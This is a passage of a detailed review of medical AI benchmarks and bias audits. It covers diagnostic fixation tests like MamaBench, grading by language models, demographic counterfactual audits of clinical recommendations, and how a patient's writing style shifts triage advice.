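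| Temporal shift | High blood pressure first found at 30 weeks (caused by pregnancy) | High blood pressure first found at 10 weeks (present before pregnancy) |
| Comorbidity introduction | New pre-eclampsia in a healthy woman | Pre-eclampsia in a woman with long-standing high blood pressure (superimposed pre-eclampsia) |

In *MamaReason* (2026), a later paper from the same organisation, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues tested their own model, adapted from Google's Gemma 4 31B. The paper summarises a real pair of cases. In the base case, a three-day-old baby has passed no stool since birth, has a swollen, tense abdomen and is feeding poorly. The reference diagnosis is Hirschsprung's disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. In the edited case, the baby is two days old, has passed stool after mild treatment, has a soft, slightly swollen abdomen and is feeding well. The reference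 diagnosis is now meconium plug syndrome, a temporary blockage.

This edit changes four details, so it is much larger than the one-sentence edits in MedEinst. The model still answered "Hirschsprung disease" to the edited case. Its reasoning took the new details into account and described meconium plug syndrome as a better fit for the feeding and the stool, but then alternated between the two diagnoses until the model ran out of space.

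The main MamaBench results cover eight setups. Some use retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages in medical reference texts and adds them to the prompt. The counts below are out of 217 and were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Retrieval | Base case right | Both right | Bias Trap Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | none | 119 | 59 | 50.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | none | 165 | 99 | 40.0% |
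| Nemotron 120B | none | 157 | 102 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 168 | 125 | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 178 | 132 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | standard | 168 | 101 | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o | full | 167 | 107 | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | full | 177 | 141 | 20.3% |

Without retrieval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the base case right in 178 of 217 pairs, a base accuracy of 82.0%. It also got the edited case right in 132 of those 178 pairs, for a robust accuracy of 132 ÷ 217 = 60.8%. It got the edited case wrong in the other 46, for a Bias Trap Rate of 46 ÷ 178 = 25.8%. Sampling error on that rate is about 6 points either way, so the table doesn't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 really differ.

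"Full" retrieval is the researchers' own method. They found that the two versions of a case are so similar that an ordinary search returns nearly the same passages for both. Their software therefore lists the findings in the case, checks whether the retrieved passages cover each one, and searches again for any that aren't covered. They also prompt the model to account for every finding. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method added nine pairs to the 132.

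The paper also concludes that standard retrieval does not help, but it compares GPT-4o with retrieval to a different model, Kimi K2.5, and reports no results for GPT-4o without retrieval.

### Testing for fixation

Adewuyi and colleagues define diagnostic fixation as getting the base case right and then repeating its diagnosis for the edited case, but their Bias Trap Rate counts any wrong answer to the edited case. If a model changed its diagnosis from Hirschsprung's disease to an infection for the second baby, that would still count as a trap. The two benchmarks' rates are therefore not comparable. GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71% instead of 52% under MamaBench's formula.

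MamaBench's rate also lacks a comparison with cases where the model got the base question wrong. A model that fails 36% of edited cases after a correct base answer might fail the same share after a wrong one. The results for GPT-4o and the final version of MamaReason (after reinforcement learning) include the counts needed to check this.

| Setup | Edited case failed after a correct base answer | Edited case failed after a wrong base answer |
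|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, five retrieved passages | 61 of 155 (39.4%) | 26 of 62 (41.9%) |
| GPT-4o, with a coverage check but no second search | 61 of 155 (39.4%) | 25 of 62 (40.3%) |
| GPT-4o, five passages and reasoning instructions | 62 of 163 (38.0%) | 19 of 54 (35.2%) |
| GPT-4o, full retrieval | 60 of 167 (35.9%) | 18 of 50 (36.0%) |
| MamaReason model | 42 of 180 (23.3%) | 16 of 37 (43.2%) |

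With full retrieval, GPT-4o failed 35.9% of all edited cases (78 of 217) and the same share of those where it had answered the base case correctly, so a correct base answer did not predict failure. For the MamaReason model, a correct base answer predicted success on the edited case, as one would expect if some pairs are about harder topics than others.

The drop from base accuracy to robust accuracy is also less alarming than it looks, because robust accuracy requires two correct answers and base accuracy requires only one. GPT-4o with full retrieval got 77.0% of base cases and 64.1% of edited cases right. If these had been unrelated questions, it would be expected to get both right 0.770 × 0.641 = 49.4% of the time, almost the same as its robust accuracy of 49.3%.

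The edited cases seem to be harder, since GPT-4o failed 36% of them and 23% of the base cases. Fixation could cause this, but the clinicians could also have tended to start with a textbook illness and edit it into a less familiar one.

None of this rules out fixation. A model that knows a topic well should do better on both cases, and this advantage could hide a tendency to repeat the first diagnosis. To find out, Adewuyi and colleagues would have to count how many of the 60 failures repeated the first diagnosis. They could adapt the grading instructions from *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which tests whether a clinician's argument changes a model's diagnosis. *Clinician input* uses separate labels for an unchanged diagnosis, a change to the clinician's diagnosis and a change to something else.

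The same gap weakens a claim of "anchoring" in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), where models received more patient data in successive rounds. Of 323 diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 212 were still not fully correct by the third. But this measure would count a model as anchoring even if it replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. Of the 307 initially correct diagnoses, 156 got worse, usually by becoming only partly correct, so models were certainly changing their answers.

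### Edits written by the tested model

Purkayastha and colleagues, whose test of race and sex phrases appeared earlier, also had each of their six models write its own edits. For each of 150 exam questions, they chose as a target the first listed option that differed from the model's answer. The model then had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and answer the new version. An attempt was valid if the model chose the target and the change was plausible and small.

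One question asks for a dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a man who weighs 50 kg. The answer is 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units. In a valid attempt to change the answer to 3,000 units, MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, doubled the man's weight to 100 kg.

Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. The other 672 failed in four ways:

| Failure | Attempts | What happened |
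|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 385 | The answer did not move to the target |
| Too dramatic | 175 | The model changed more of the case than necessary |
| Circular | 104 | The model restated the target instead of changing a clinical fact |
| Format | 8 | The software could not read the output |

MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, and no other model exceeded 25.3%. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but wrote a valid edit only 10.0% of the time.

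Writing an edit that changes the correct answer is a different skill from responding to somebody else's edit. In one failed attempt, the patient was a young man with an inflamed bowel, and the task was to identify the biopsy finding most specific to his condition. GPT-4o mini changed the patient to a woman and gave the same answer as before, which was still correct because the patient's sex has no bearing on the biopsy. The model failed at writing the edit, so this isn't evidence that it would ignore a decisive finding.

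Some targets were also unreasonable. Another option in the heparin question is 30 units, which would be correct only for a patient weighing 1 kg. Each attempt started from the model's own answer, right or wrong, so the target was sometimes the option that was already correct. The automatic judge scored only whether the change was realistic, so an attempt could count as valid even when the target was wrong for the new case. GPT-4o mini made 837 of these judgements and MedGemma made the other 63. Both were among the models tested, and no clinician checked their judgements.

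### Marking by another language model

MamaBench has no answer choices, so a marker has to decide whether "varicella" matches "chicken pox". Adewuyi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and told it to accept different names for the same illness but reject answers that omit a detail that would change the treatment. They acknowledge that the marker's blind spots could bias the scores. Claude Opus 4.5 also comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, which is a reason to have people check its marks.

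The MamaReason study includes a small check of this kind on its automatic marker. Two clinicians reviewed 35 answers, 10 that the marker had accepted and 25 that it had rejected. Neither disputed an acceptance, but one thought 9 of the rejections were wrong and the other thought 2 were. These figures are only a rough guide, because Adewuyi and colleagues had picked out mostly failures and the clinicians could see the marker's verdict. Still, the marker seems too strict, which would make the Bias Trap Rate too high. If the same shares of the model's 42 failures after a correct base answer were wrongly rejected, its rate would fall from 23.3% to about 15% by the first clinician's standard and 21% by the second's.

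A strict marker can also make an incomplete answer look like a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the model's reasoning reached a diagnosis the marker accepts, heavy bleeding after birth caused by a clotting problem, but its final answer mentioned only the bleeding and the marker rejected it. The marker is still fairly consistent: when two versions of the model gave identical answers, the verdicts differed in only five or six of the 434 cases. One changed verdict moves robust accuracy by at most 0.46 points.

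Unfinished answers had a much larger effect. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, the model failed to give a usable answer in 94 of the 434 cases. A pair fails if either answer is missing, so missing answers in 22% of cases caused 38% of the pairs to fail. Robust accuracy was 45.2% when missing answers counted as errors, and 63.6% after the researchers prompted the model to finish. In 75 of the 94 cases, the model had already clearly chosen a diagnosis in its reasoning, and in 67 of those its finished answer was the same. A reader who saw only the 45.2% might blame the model's medical judgement for failures caused largely by the token limit.

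### Deciding that the diagnosis has changed

Keeping the old diagnosis is a mistake only if the new one fits the edited description better. For MedEinst, three models had to judge whether the edited description made the new diagnosis "plausible and likely", but not whether it was now more likely than the old one. Two of these judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually kept the old diagnosis when they took the test themselves. They may have reasoned badly on the test, or they may have approved cases in which both diagnoses were reasonable.

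The chest pain case could be one of these. A previous clot makes a pulmonary embolism much more likely, but the patient is still a young smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs, and a doctor would want a scan before choosing a diagnosis. The second baby's case could be another, since some newborns with a meconium plug turn out to have Hirschsprung's disease.

Four physicians checked 1,500 of the MedEinst pairs against seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether the diagnoses were appropriate, and 96.1% passed. If the unchecked pairs are equally good, about 150 of them are faulty, too few to explain Bias Trap Rates of 40% to 60%. But agreeing with a proposed diagnosis is easier than arriving at it. A stricter check would give doctors the edited cases without the intended diagnosis and keep only the pairs for which they named that diagnosis. It would also produce a human score to compare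 with the models' scores. Neither benchmark has a human score.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) uses a similar filter for edits that should preserve the clinical meaning. Clinicians identified the rewrites that had changed it, and the researchers recalculated the results without those rewrites. Most of the models' performance losses remained.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used real patients instead of edited descriptions. In *SUP-MIMIC*, they searched intensive care records for pairs of patients with similar measurements, only one of whom had a particular diagnosis. Models had to say whether each patient had that diagnosis. GPT-4o answered correctly for about 68% of patients, but for both patients in only 37% of pairs. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58% and 20%. Part of the drop comes from the scoring method, because a model that always answered "no" would get 50% of patients right but no pairs.

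The models' errors also differed from fixation. Across the study's tasks, Llama 3.3 recognised the disease in 36% of the patients who had it and ruled it out in 80% of those who did not, so it mainly erred by missing illness. Because the study used real patients, it avoided the impossible combinations of findings that some of the edited vital signs created. However, its correct answers are the hospital's diagnosis codes, which can be incomplete, as van Aken and colleagues found.

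## Changing only the patient's social description in a case vignette

Bias audits change only the patient's race, sex, income or housing, not the illness as in MedEinst and MamaBench, and check whether the model still recommends the same care. Van Aken and colleagues made similar social edits in hospital notes. A vignette gives the tester more control because its author can leave out other clues to the patient's background.

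### From doctors to models

The design comes from experiments on people. In one, Weisse and colleagues gave physicians short cases of patients in pain, varied the patient's race and sex, and asked whether they would treat the pain and with what dose. Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021), in *Q-Pain*, point out that this experiment had only three cases and that different physicians saw different versions of the same case, so differences between the physicians could affect the comparison. Showing one physician every version would reveal the experiment's purpose. A language model remembers nothing from one separate prompt to the next, so a tester can show it every version of every case.

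The standard that these audits apply is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction Ŷ for a person with characteristics x in group a is fair if, for every other group a′ and every possible prediction y:

P(Ŷ = y had the person been in group a | x, a) = P(Ŷ = y had the person been in group a′ | x, a)

The right-hand side describes the same person in a world where their group had been different, along with everything that their group would have changed, such as where they grew up. A vignette audit tests something narrower. With f for the model, it checks whether

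f(case, label a) = f(case, label a′)

A model that ignored the word "Black" but gave worse advice to people from certain neighbourhoods could pass the second test and fail the first.

Q-Pain, an early audit of this kind, contains 55 cases covering five types of pain, such as cancer pain and pain after surgery. In 50 of them, the patient needs a strong painkiller, and both the low and the high dose offered are acceptable. The other five, in which the correct answer is "No", serve only as worked examples. The researchers wrote each of the 50 cases for a man and a woman of each of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), which made 400 prompts. Before each case, they placed three worked examples that did not state the patient's race or sex. They recorded the probability that GPT-3 would answer "No".

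GPT-3's probability of answering "No" to pain relief averaged 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men. Logé and colleagues describe Black women as 7% more likely to be refused pain relief, based on the ratio of these figures. The difference is 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.4). But the probability of "No" never reached 50%, so the more probable answer was to treat every patient, and the flip rate was zero. GPT-2, an older model, showed a different pattern, in which Asian men generally fared worst.

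The researchers also changed the patient's first name to suit each race and sex, so the test cannot separate the effect of "Black woman" from that of "Latonya". Both models sometimes called the patient by the wrong name, mostly when the name was Asian. Logé and colleagues suggested adding a description unrelated to race or sex, such as "short", to see how much any extra word matters. Later researchers reanalysed Q-Pain with harmless rewordings.

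### Thirty-two versions of an emergency case

Omar, Soffer and colleagues scaled the design up. Their preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, covered 500 emergency cases, and the final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, covered 1,000. The researchers tested nine models on each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, producing more than 1.7 million outputs, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. They asked the models how urgent the case was, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to order a mental health assessment.

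The models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. Mad in America's *AI Medical Advice Biased Against Marginalized People* quotes the researchers as saying that, for some LGBTQIA+ labels, the models recommended mental health assessments "six to seven times more often than clinically indicated".

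That figure needs careful reading because the study used two comparisons. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) describes them as a baseline from physicians and each model's own answer to the case without a label. "Clinically indicated" refers to the physicians' baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that physicians would order an assessment for 10% of patients, while a model orders one for 30% when the case has no label and for 65% when the label is "gay man". The model's rate with the label is 6.5 times the physicians' rate, but adding the label only about doubled the model's own rate. The rest of the gap is there because the model orders three times as many assessments as physicians even without a label. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, repeats the figure as a comparison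 with other groups of patients, which is a different claim.

The result persisted in a newer model. *New model old risks sociodemographic bias and adversarial hallucinations vulnerability* reports a rerun on 500 cases with GPT-5, which recommended mental health screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels. GPT-4o had done so for 41% to 73% of comparable groups. But the direction of the effect can change with the type of case. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 100 invented cases of dizziness. Mental health referrals again varied most, especially in ambiguous cases, but Black transgender women received fewer of them.

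### An eating disorder with and without clear symptoms

For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote clear cases of anorexia nervosa, in which the patient counts every calorie and still fears gaining weight despite medical warnings, and ambiguous cases, in which the patient has lost weight but the reason is uncertain. Each vignette opened with a header giving the patient's sex, race, age group, income level, English proficiency and whether they lived in a city, which made 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 possible headers. Combining these with two levels of clarity and three writing styles gave 1,152 vignettes.

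The researchers tested a cheaper and a more advanced model from each of five developers, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Each model had to name a single diagnosis. On the clear cases, almost every answer was anorexia. On the ambiguous ones, only 23.6% were, and the answers varied greatly with the header:

| Race in the header | Anorexia | Major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
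| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |

(The last figure is calculated from the published averages.) The prompt may have made some of these answers more likely, since it gave "Major Depressive Disorder" and "Anorexia Nervosa" as examples of how to reply.

McCalla and colleagues summarise the difference in depression diagnoses as an odds ratio of 6.09 for Black compared with White patients. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

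odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

odds ratio = odds for Black patients ÷ odds for White patients

An odds ratio of 6.09 does not make the diagnosis six times as likely. If 10% of White patients received it, their odds would be 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111. The odds for Black patients would be 0.111 × 6.09 = 0.677, which corresponds to a probability of 0.677 ÷ 1.677, or about 40%. That is four times as likely. The gap between the two measures grows as the diagnosis becomes more common:

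| Rate for White patients | Rate for Black patients at an odds ratio of 6.09 | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 5.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 4.0 |
| 24.8% | 67% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 86% | 1.7 |

The abstract says that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" to receive the diagnosis, but the rates were 62% and 24.8%, which makes it 2.5 times as likely. The odds ratio calculated directly from these rates is about 4.9. The published odds ratio of 6.09 is larger mainly because it comes from a regression that compares patients within the same language model and with otherwise similar headers, which usually moves odds ratios away from 1.

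### Opposite effects for men and women

The average also combines two very different results. Across all ten models, White women received no depression diagnoses at all in 720 answers. The White average of 24.8% therefore comes entirely from men, about half of whom received the diagnosis. A second regression, which lets the effect of race differ by sex, gives an odds ratio of 0.48 for Black men compared with White men. From these figures one can estimate the rates for all four groups:

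| Depression diagnoses | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | about 50% | 0% | 24.8% |
| Black | about 33% | about 90% | 62% |

The label "Black" made a depression diagnosis less likely for men and far more likely for women. McCalla and colleagues report this interaction and warn that its estimates are unstable. They still present the 6.09 as a stable effect for Black patients in general, even though it describes neither sex well.

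None of the ten models gave White women the diagnosis, even though they disagreed widely about the ambiguous cases, with depression rates from 24.6% to 62.2%. The models may share a very strong stereotype, but a mistake in assembling the vignettes that gave some groups a different clinical text could produce the same pattern. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical character for character. The result is surprising enough to justify checking this, which another researcher could do quickly because they have published all the vignettes.

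### Why clear cases can hide a bias

The clear cases alone would have suggested that the models treated everyone equally, because a label barely changes the probability of a diagnosis when the symptoms strongly support it. Suppose that a label divides the odds of an anorexia diagnosis by five. If the symptoms alone would give a probability of 50%, the label lowers it to 17%. If they would give 99.9%, the label lowers it only to 99.5%. A model that returns only its most likely answer will then return "anorexia" with or without the label, so a test using only clear cases would miss the label's effect.

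Ambiguous cases do not always reveal differences in how models treat patients from different backgrounds. Nantakeeratipat (2026), in *Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten clear and five ambiguous cases of gum disease, each with 42 patient backgrounds. Neither model's answers varied significantly with the background in either type of case. Nantakeeratipat concludes that both models are neutral, but five ambiguous cases are too few to establish this. The clear cases were also harder for the models than intended, since GPT-4o got both the stage and the grade of the disease right 70.5% of the time and Gemini 33.3%. Even so, the study is a useful counterexample to the idea that models fall back on stereotypes whenever they are unsure. Gum disease may have fewer stereotypes attached to it than eating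 disorders do.

### Three texts behind 576 vignettes

The eating disorder study covers less clinical variety than its 1,152 vignettes would suggest. Only the header changes within each writing style and level of clarity, so the study seems to use just six clinical texts. All the demographic findings come from the 576 ambiguous vignettes, which seem to use only three of those texts.

The odds ratio of 6.09 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.13 to 7.24. McCalla and colleagues calculated this interval by allowing for similarity between answers from the same language model, but not between answers about the same text. The narrow interval means that the result is precise for these three texts, but it can't be used to predict the result for a fourth.

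To see how much this could matter, suppose the odds ratios for the three texts, analysed separately, were 3, 6 and 12. Researchers average odds ratios on a logarithmic scale, where these values are 1.10, 1.79 and 2.48. Their mean is 1.79, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 6. Their standard deviation is 0.69, so the standard error is 0.69 ÷ √3 = 0.40. With only three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, from 0.07 to 3.51, which converts back to odds ratios from about 1.1 to 34. Writing more cases would narrow this interval, but adding more headers or language models would hardly change it.

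The Black–White odds ratio for depression was above 1 in all ten models, ranging from 2.69 to 11.72, so the result doesn't depend on a single developer's training. But this replication covers only three texts, because every model was given the same ones.

### Which results recur

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* is similarly limited by its small number of cases. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave three Chinese models (Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan) 19 cases with 32 patient backgrounds each, and ran every prompt 25 times. With 45,600 answers in total, even a difference of about one percentage point in referrals between Han and minority patients was statistically significant.

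The patient's background changed the ranking of the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group consistently did worse. Education had one of the largest effects. In a case of panic attack, Qwen included the correct diagnosis in its top three for 98.3% of patients with little education and 30.8% of those with a degree. The models referred uninsured patients to other hospitals 4.5 points more often, mainly because of Qwen. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a possible refusal to treat. They found no differences in recommendations for scans, unlike Omar, Soffer and colleagues, who found that wealthier patients were recommended more scans.

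Results on pain treatment also conflict. GPT-3 was slightly less inclined to treat women's pain, and the Chinese models also agreed more strongly with pain treatment for men, by 0.13 and 0.17 points on a five-point scale in two of the cases. For race, the direction of the difference seems to have reversed since GPT-3. A newsletter by Patel describes a test of ten newer models on 1,000 pain cases, in which the models recommended more or stronger opioids for patients labelled Black. They also rated those patients at higher risk of addiction.

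TechTarget describes another audit, in which researchers gave models ten psychiatric cases with the patient's race unstated, implied by a name or stated outright. Diagnoses were fairly consistent and varied much less than in the eating disorder study. Treatment recommendations varied more than the diagnoses did.

Studies repeatedly find that models respond to social labels, and that the response depends on the model and the case. Published studies probably overstate how often this happens. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies and counted 22 that found bias, but warned that studies finding none are less likely to be published. Their count may also be too high, because they report racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11 studies, but their own table lists two of those 11 as finding no significant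 bias.

### Responding to any label at all

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, used 352 real emergency visits by children, which cover far more clinical variety. Ten models rated each child's urgency on a five-level scale. The researchers then added one phrase about the child's background, such as race or insurance, and ran the model again. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such information. The table shows how often the rating changed in Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, and in a version that they had fine-tuned for triage.

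| Added phrase | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Black | 19.0% | 4.3% |
| Speaks English | 19.0% | 6.3% |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 5.4% |
| Has commercial insurance | 19.9% | 8.5% |
| Has no insurance | 19.6% | 5.7% |
| Safety concerns at home | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Having a seizure on arrival | 85.8% | 100% |

Adding "White" changed almost as many of the original model's ratings as adding "Black", so most of the response to "Black" seems to come from adding any phrase, as with mentions of ethnicity in hospital notes. The two labels may still have changed the ratings of different children, and comparing the two versions directly would show whether they did. Some larger models were even less stable, with GPT-OSS-120B changing 53% of its ratings after a phrase about race or language was added.

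The direction of the rating changes is more informative than their total number. With the phrase "needs an interpreter", the original model rated 17% of children as more urgent than before, compared with 5% with "speaks English". This difference is too large to be explained by the presence of an added phrase alone.

The seizure in the last row is a positive control, an edit that should change the rating. It shows that the fine-tuned model did not become stable by ignoring everything added to the prompt. But it may have learned to ignore too much. When "safety concerns at home" was added, the original model rated 33% of the children as more urgent, and the fine-tuned model only 4%. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that such concerns can be a legitimate reason for urgency, even though their prompt listed them among the things to ignore.

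### What a label stands for

A changed answer shows that the model responded to the label. Whether the response is unfair depends partly on what a careful reader should infer from the label. The label may carry medical information, as "homeless" does for a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home to rest. A reader may also learn something from the label's inclusion. Doctors rarely write that a patient is heterosexual or has stable housing, so when they do, a reader could reasonably suspect that the detail matters to the case.

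One argument for treating every difference as unfair is that the researchers chose cases in which the symptoms and test results should determine the answer, so two patients with the same findings ought to get the same care. Another is that race is a crude proxy for the biology or life history that might matter, and medicine has a poor record of using it. For many years, American laboratories used a formula that gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than White patients with the same blood test, which could delay their access to a transplant. A task force of kidney specialists recommended removing race from the calculation in 2021, but a strict rule against differences would have excluded it from the start.

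The opposing argument is that a good doctor uses base rates, meaning how common each illness is among similar patients. Bayes' rule describes how these combine with the evidence in a case:

odds of illness A over B = (how common A is ÷ how common B is) × (how well the findings fit A ÷ how well they fit B)

In an ambiguous case, the findings fit both illnesses about equally well, so the last term is close to 1 and the answer depends mostly on the base rates. A model that used accurate base rates would therefore give different answers to different groups mainly in ambiguous cases, and so would a prejudiced model. Using ambiguous cases makes a test more sensitive to both accurate base rates and prejudice, but it cannot show which one caused the difference.

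Medical evidence can sometimes show whether a difference in diagnosis between groups is justified. Anorexia is much more common in women, but the models in the eating disorder study diagnosed it in 29.8% of men and 17.5% of women. American surveys have generally not found more depression among Black adults than White adults, so base rates do not explain the depression results either. The claim that Black patients would miss out on treatment for anorexia is harder to support. In the ambiguous case that McCalla and colleagues print, the patient denies any preoccupation with food or weight and has no apparent problem with body image. Anorexia may well be the wrong diagnosis, in which case the patients who received it were the ones misdiagnosed.

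Omar, Soffer and colleagues included physicians' judgements in their study for comparison, but physicians may share the models' biases. A strict rule that a model's answer must never change with the patient's social description avoids that problem, but it would also forbid a model to consider sex when a patient has lower abdominal pain. It is probably more sensible to treat an unexplained difference as a fault until someone produces medical evidence for it, and to apply this standard more strictly to race, where good evidence is rarer, than to sex or age.

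A further philosophical objection is that changing only race may be impossible. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann discusses a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, goes undercover as a White man. She accepts that experimenters can change the signs of race, as the sketch and many studies with fictitious job applicants do, but she objects to treating race as nothing more than those signs. If race is a social position, made up of a history and the way institutions treat people, then no one can change it and leave everything else about the person the same. She concludes that measuring the effect of a sign cannot by itself identify discrimination, because calling an act discriminatory also requires an account of what the category is and why acting on it in that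 way is wrong.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to algorithms in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). In causal models of fairness, sex is usually one box, with arrows to other boxes such as occupation or income. This assumes that sex is a separate trait that causes the rest, and that any arrow could be changed without changing what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society.

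The objection affects what audits choose to hold constant. McCalla and colleagues varied race and income separately, so their "Black" patients were as likely to be rich as their "White" ones. On the ordinary view, this isolates the effect of race, but on Kohler-Hausmann's view it removes part of what race is in the United States, where race and income are closely tied. Q-Pain raises the same question because it changes the patient's name along with race. A statistician would call the name a confounder, but someone who thinks of race as a social position could say that the name is part of race.

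None of this makes the measurements wrong. A model receives text, so changing "White" to "Black" is a well-defined edit, and a hospital has good reason to care that it changes a diagnosis. But the tests measure the effect of a word in a header, and calling that the effect of a patient's race requires further argument.

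## Changing how a patient writes, and comparing models with human readers

Patients' messages to a clinic rarely read like clinical vignettes. Some patients exaggerate, some hedge, and many make typos. A model that responds to these habits could give two people with the same illness different advice, even if neither mentioned their race, income or housing. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Medium is the Message* by editing patients' messages in nine ways. The same group then showed human readers messages with similar edits.

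### Nine edits to a message

The messages came from two collections. r/AskaDocs contains health questions that people posted on Reddit. OncQA pairs patients' questions with short medical records of cancer patients, which GPT-4 generated. After the researchers removed posts and cases about sex-specific conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, 147 Reddit posts and 61 cancer cases remained.

Software made five of the edits using simple rules. It turned full stops into exclamation marks, put the whole text in upper or lower case, added or replaced letters at 3% of positions, or inserted spaces and line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, made the other four. It swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the message sound unsure, or added "colourful" language such as "wow" and "good heavens".

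GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then replied to each message. Llama-3-8B extracted three yes-or-no answers from each reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should receive a resource such as a test or referral. Llama-3-8B had also written some of the edits, so one of the models being tested helped produce both the messages and the results, although the researchers checked its extractions by hand.

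The models ran with some randomness, so even an unedited message could get different advice on different runs. To allow for this, the researchers ran every message three times and subtracted the rate of change between runs of the original. If rerunning the original changed 10% of answers and an edit changed 23%, for example, they would report 13 points. These are their results for managing at home, in percentage points above the change between runs:

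| Edit | Answer changed either way | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 |
| Uncertain language | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 5.07 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.28 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 | 1.79 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.05 |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
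| Lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 |
| Upper case | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 |

The last column covers only the cases with a reliable clinician's answer, about 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

### Changes in both directions

The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* wrongly describes the result as a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions". The first column also counts patients whom the models stopped advising to stay at home.

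The first two columns both appear to be shares of all cases. If so, subtracting the second from the first gives the extra changes away from self-management. For colourful language, these come to 6.41 points, almost the same as the 6.52 points towards it. For typos, they make up 6.05 of the 7.01 points of extra changes. Averaged over the nine edits, the extra changes are split almost evenly, with 3.8 points towards self-management and 3.9 away from it. The edits made this advice less stable, but on average they did not make the models recommend self-management more often.

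Advice about clinic visits did shift towards less care. Changes in that direction rose by 3.3 points on average, while changes of all kinds rose by only 2.4, so changes towards more care must have become rarer. Overall, the models recommended visits about 4 points less often.

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so the edits must have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. The corrected answers do not help a patient who needed care and was told to stay at home. Gourabathina argued to MIT News that failing to recommend a necessary visit does much more harm than recommending an unnecessary one, which is a good reason to report the two kinds of error separately.

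The researchers also repeated the test with the randomness turned off and report that the edits changed 24% of answers on average. But their table lists 24% for the unedited messages too, where the figure should be zero by definition, so readers can conclude little from this check.

### Women, men and guessed gender

After the extra-spaces edit, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. For most edits, their advice about clinic visits also changed more often for women, and more often wrongly discouraged them from going. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men overall, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay at home.

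These gaps are between different patients, like the recall gaps of Zhang and colleagues. The women and men in the two collections had different illnesses, and the collections had only 208 cases in total. The researchers could have separated gender from illness by adding the same extra spaces to the original and gender-swapped versions of each message.

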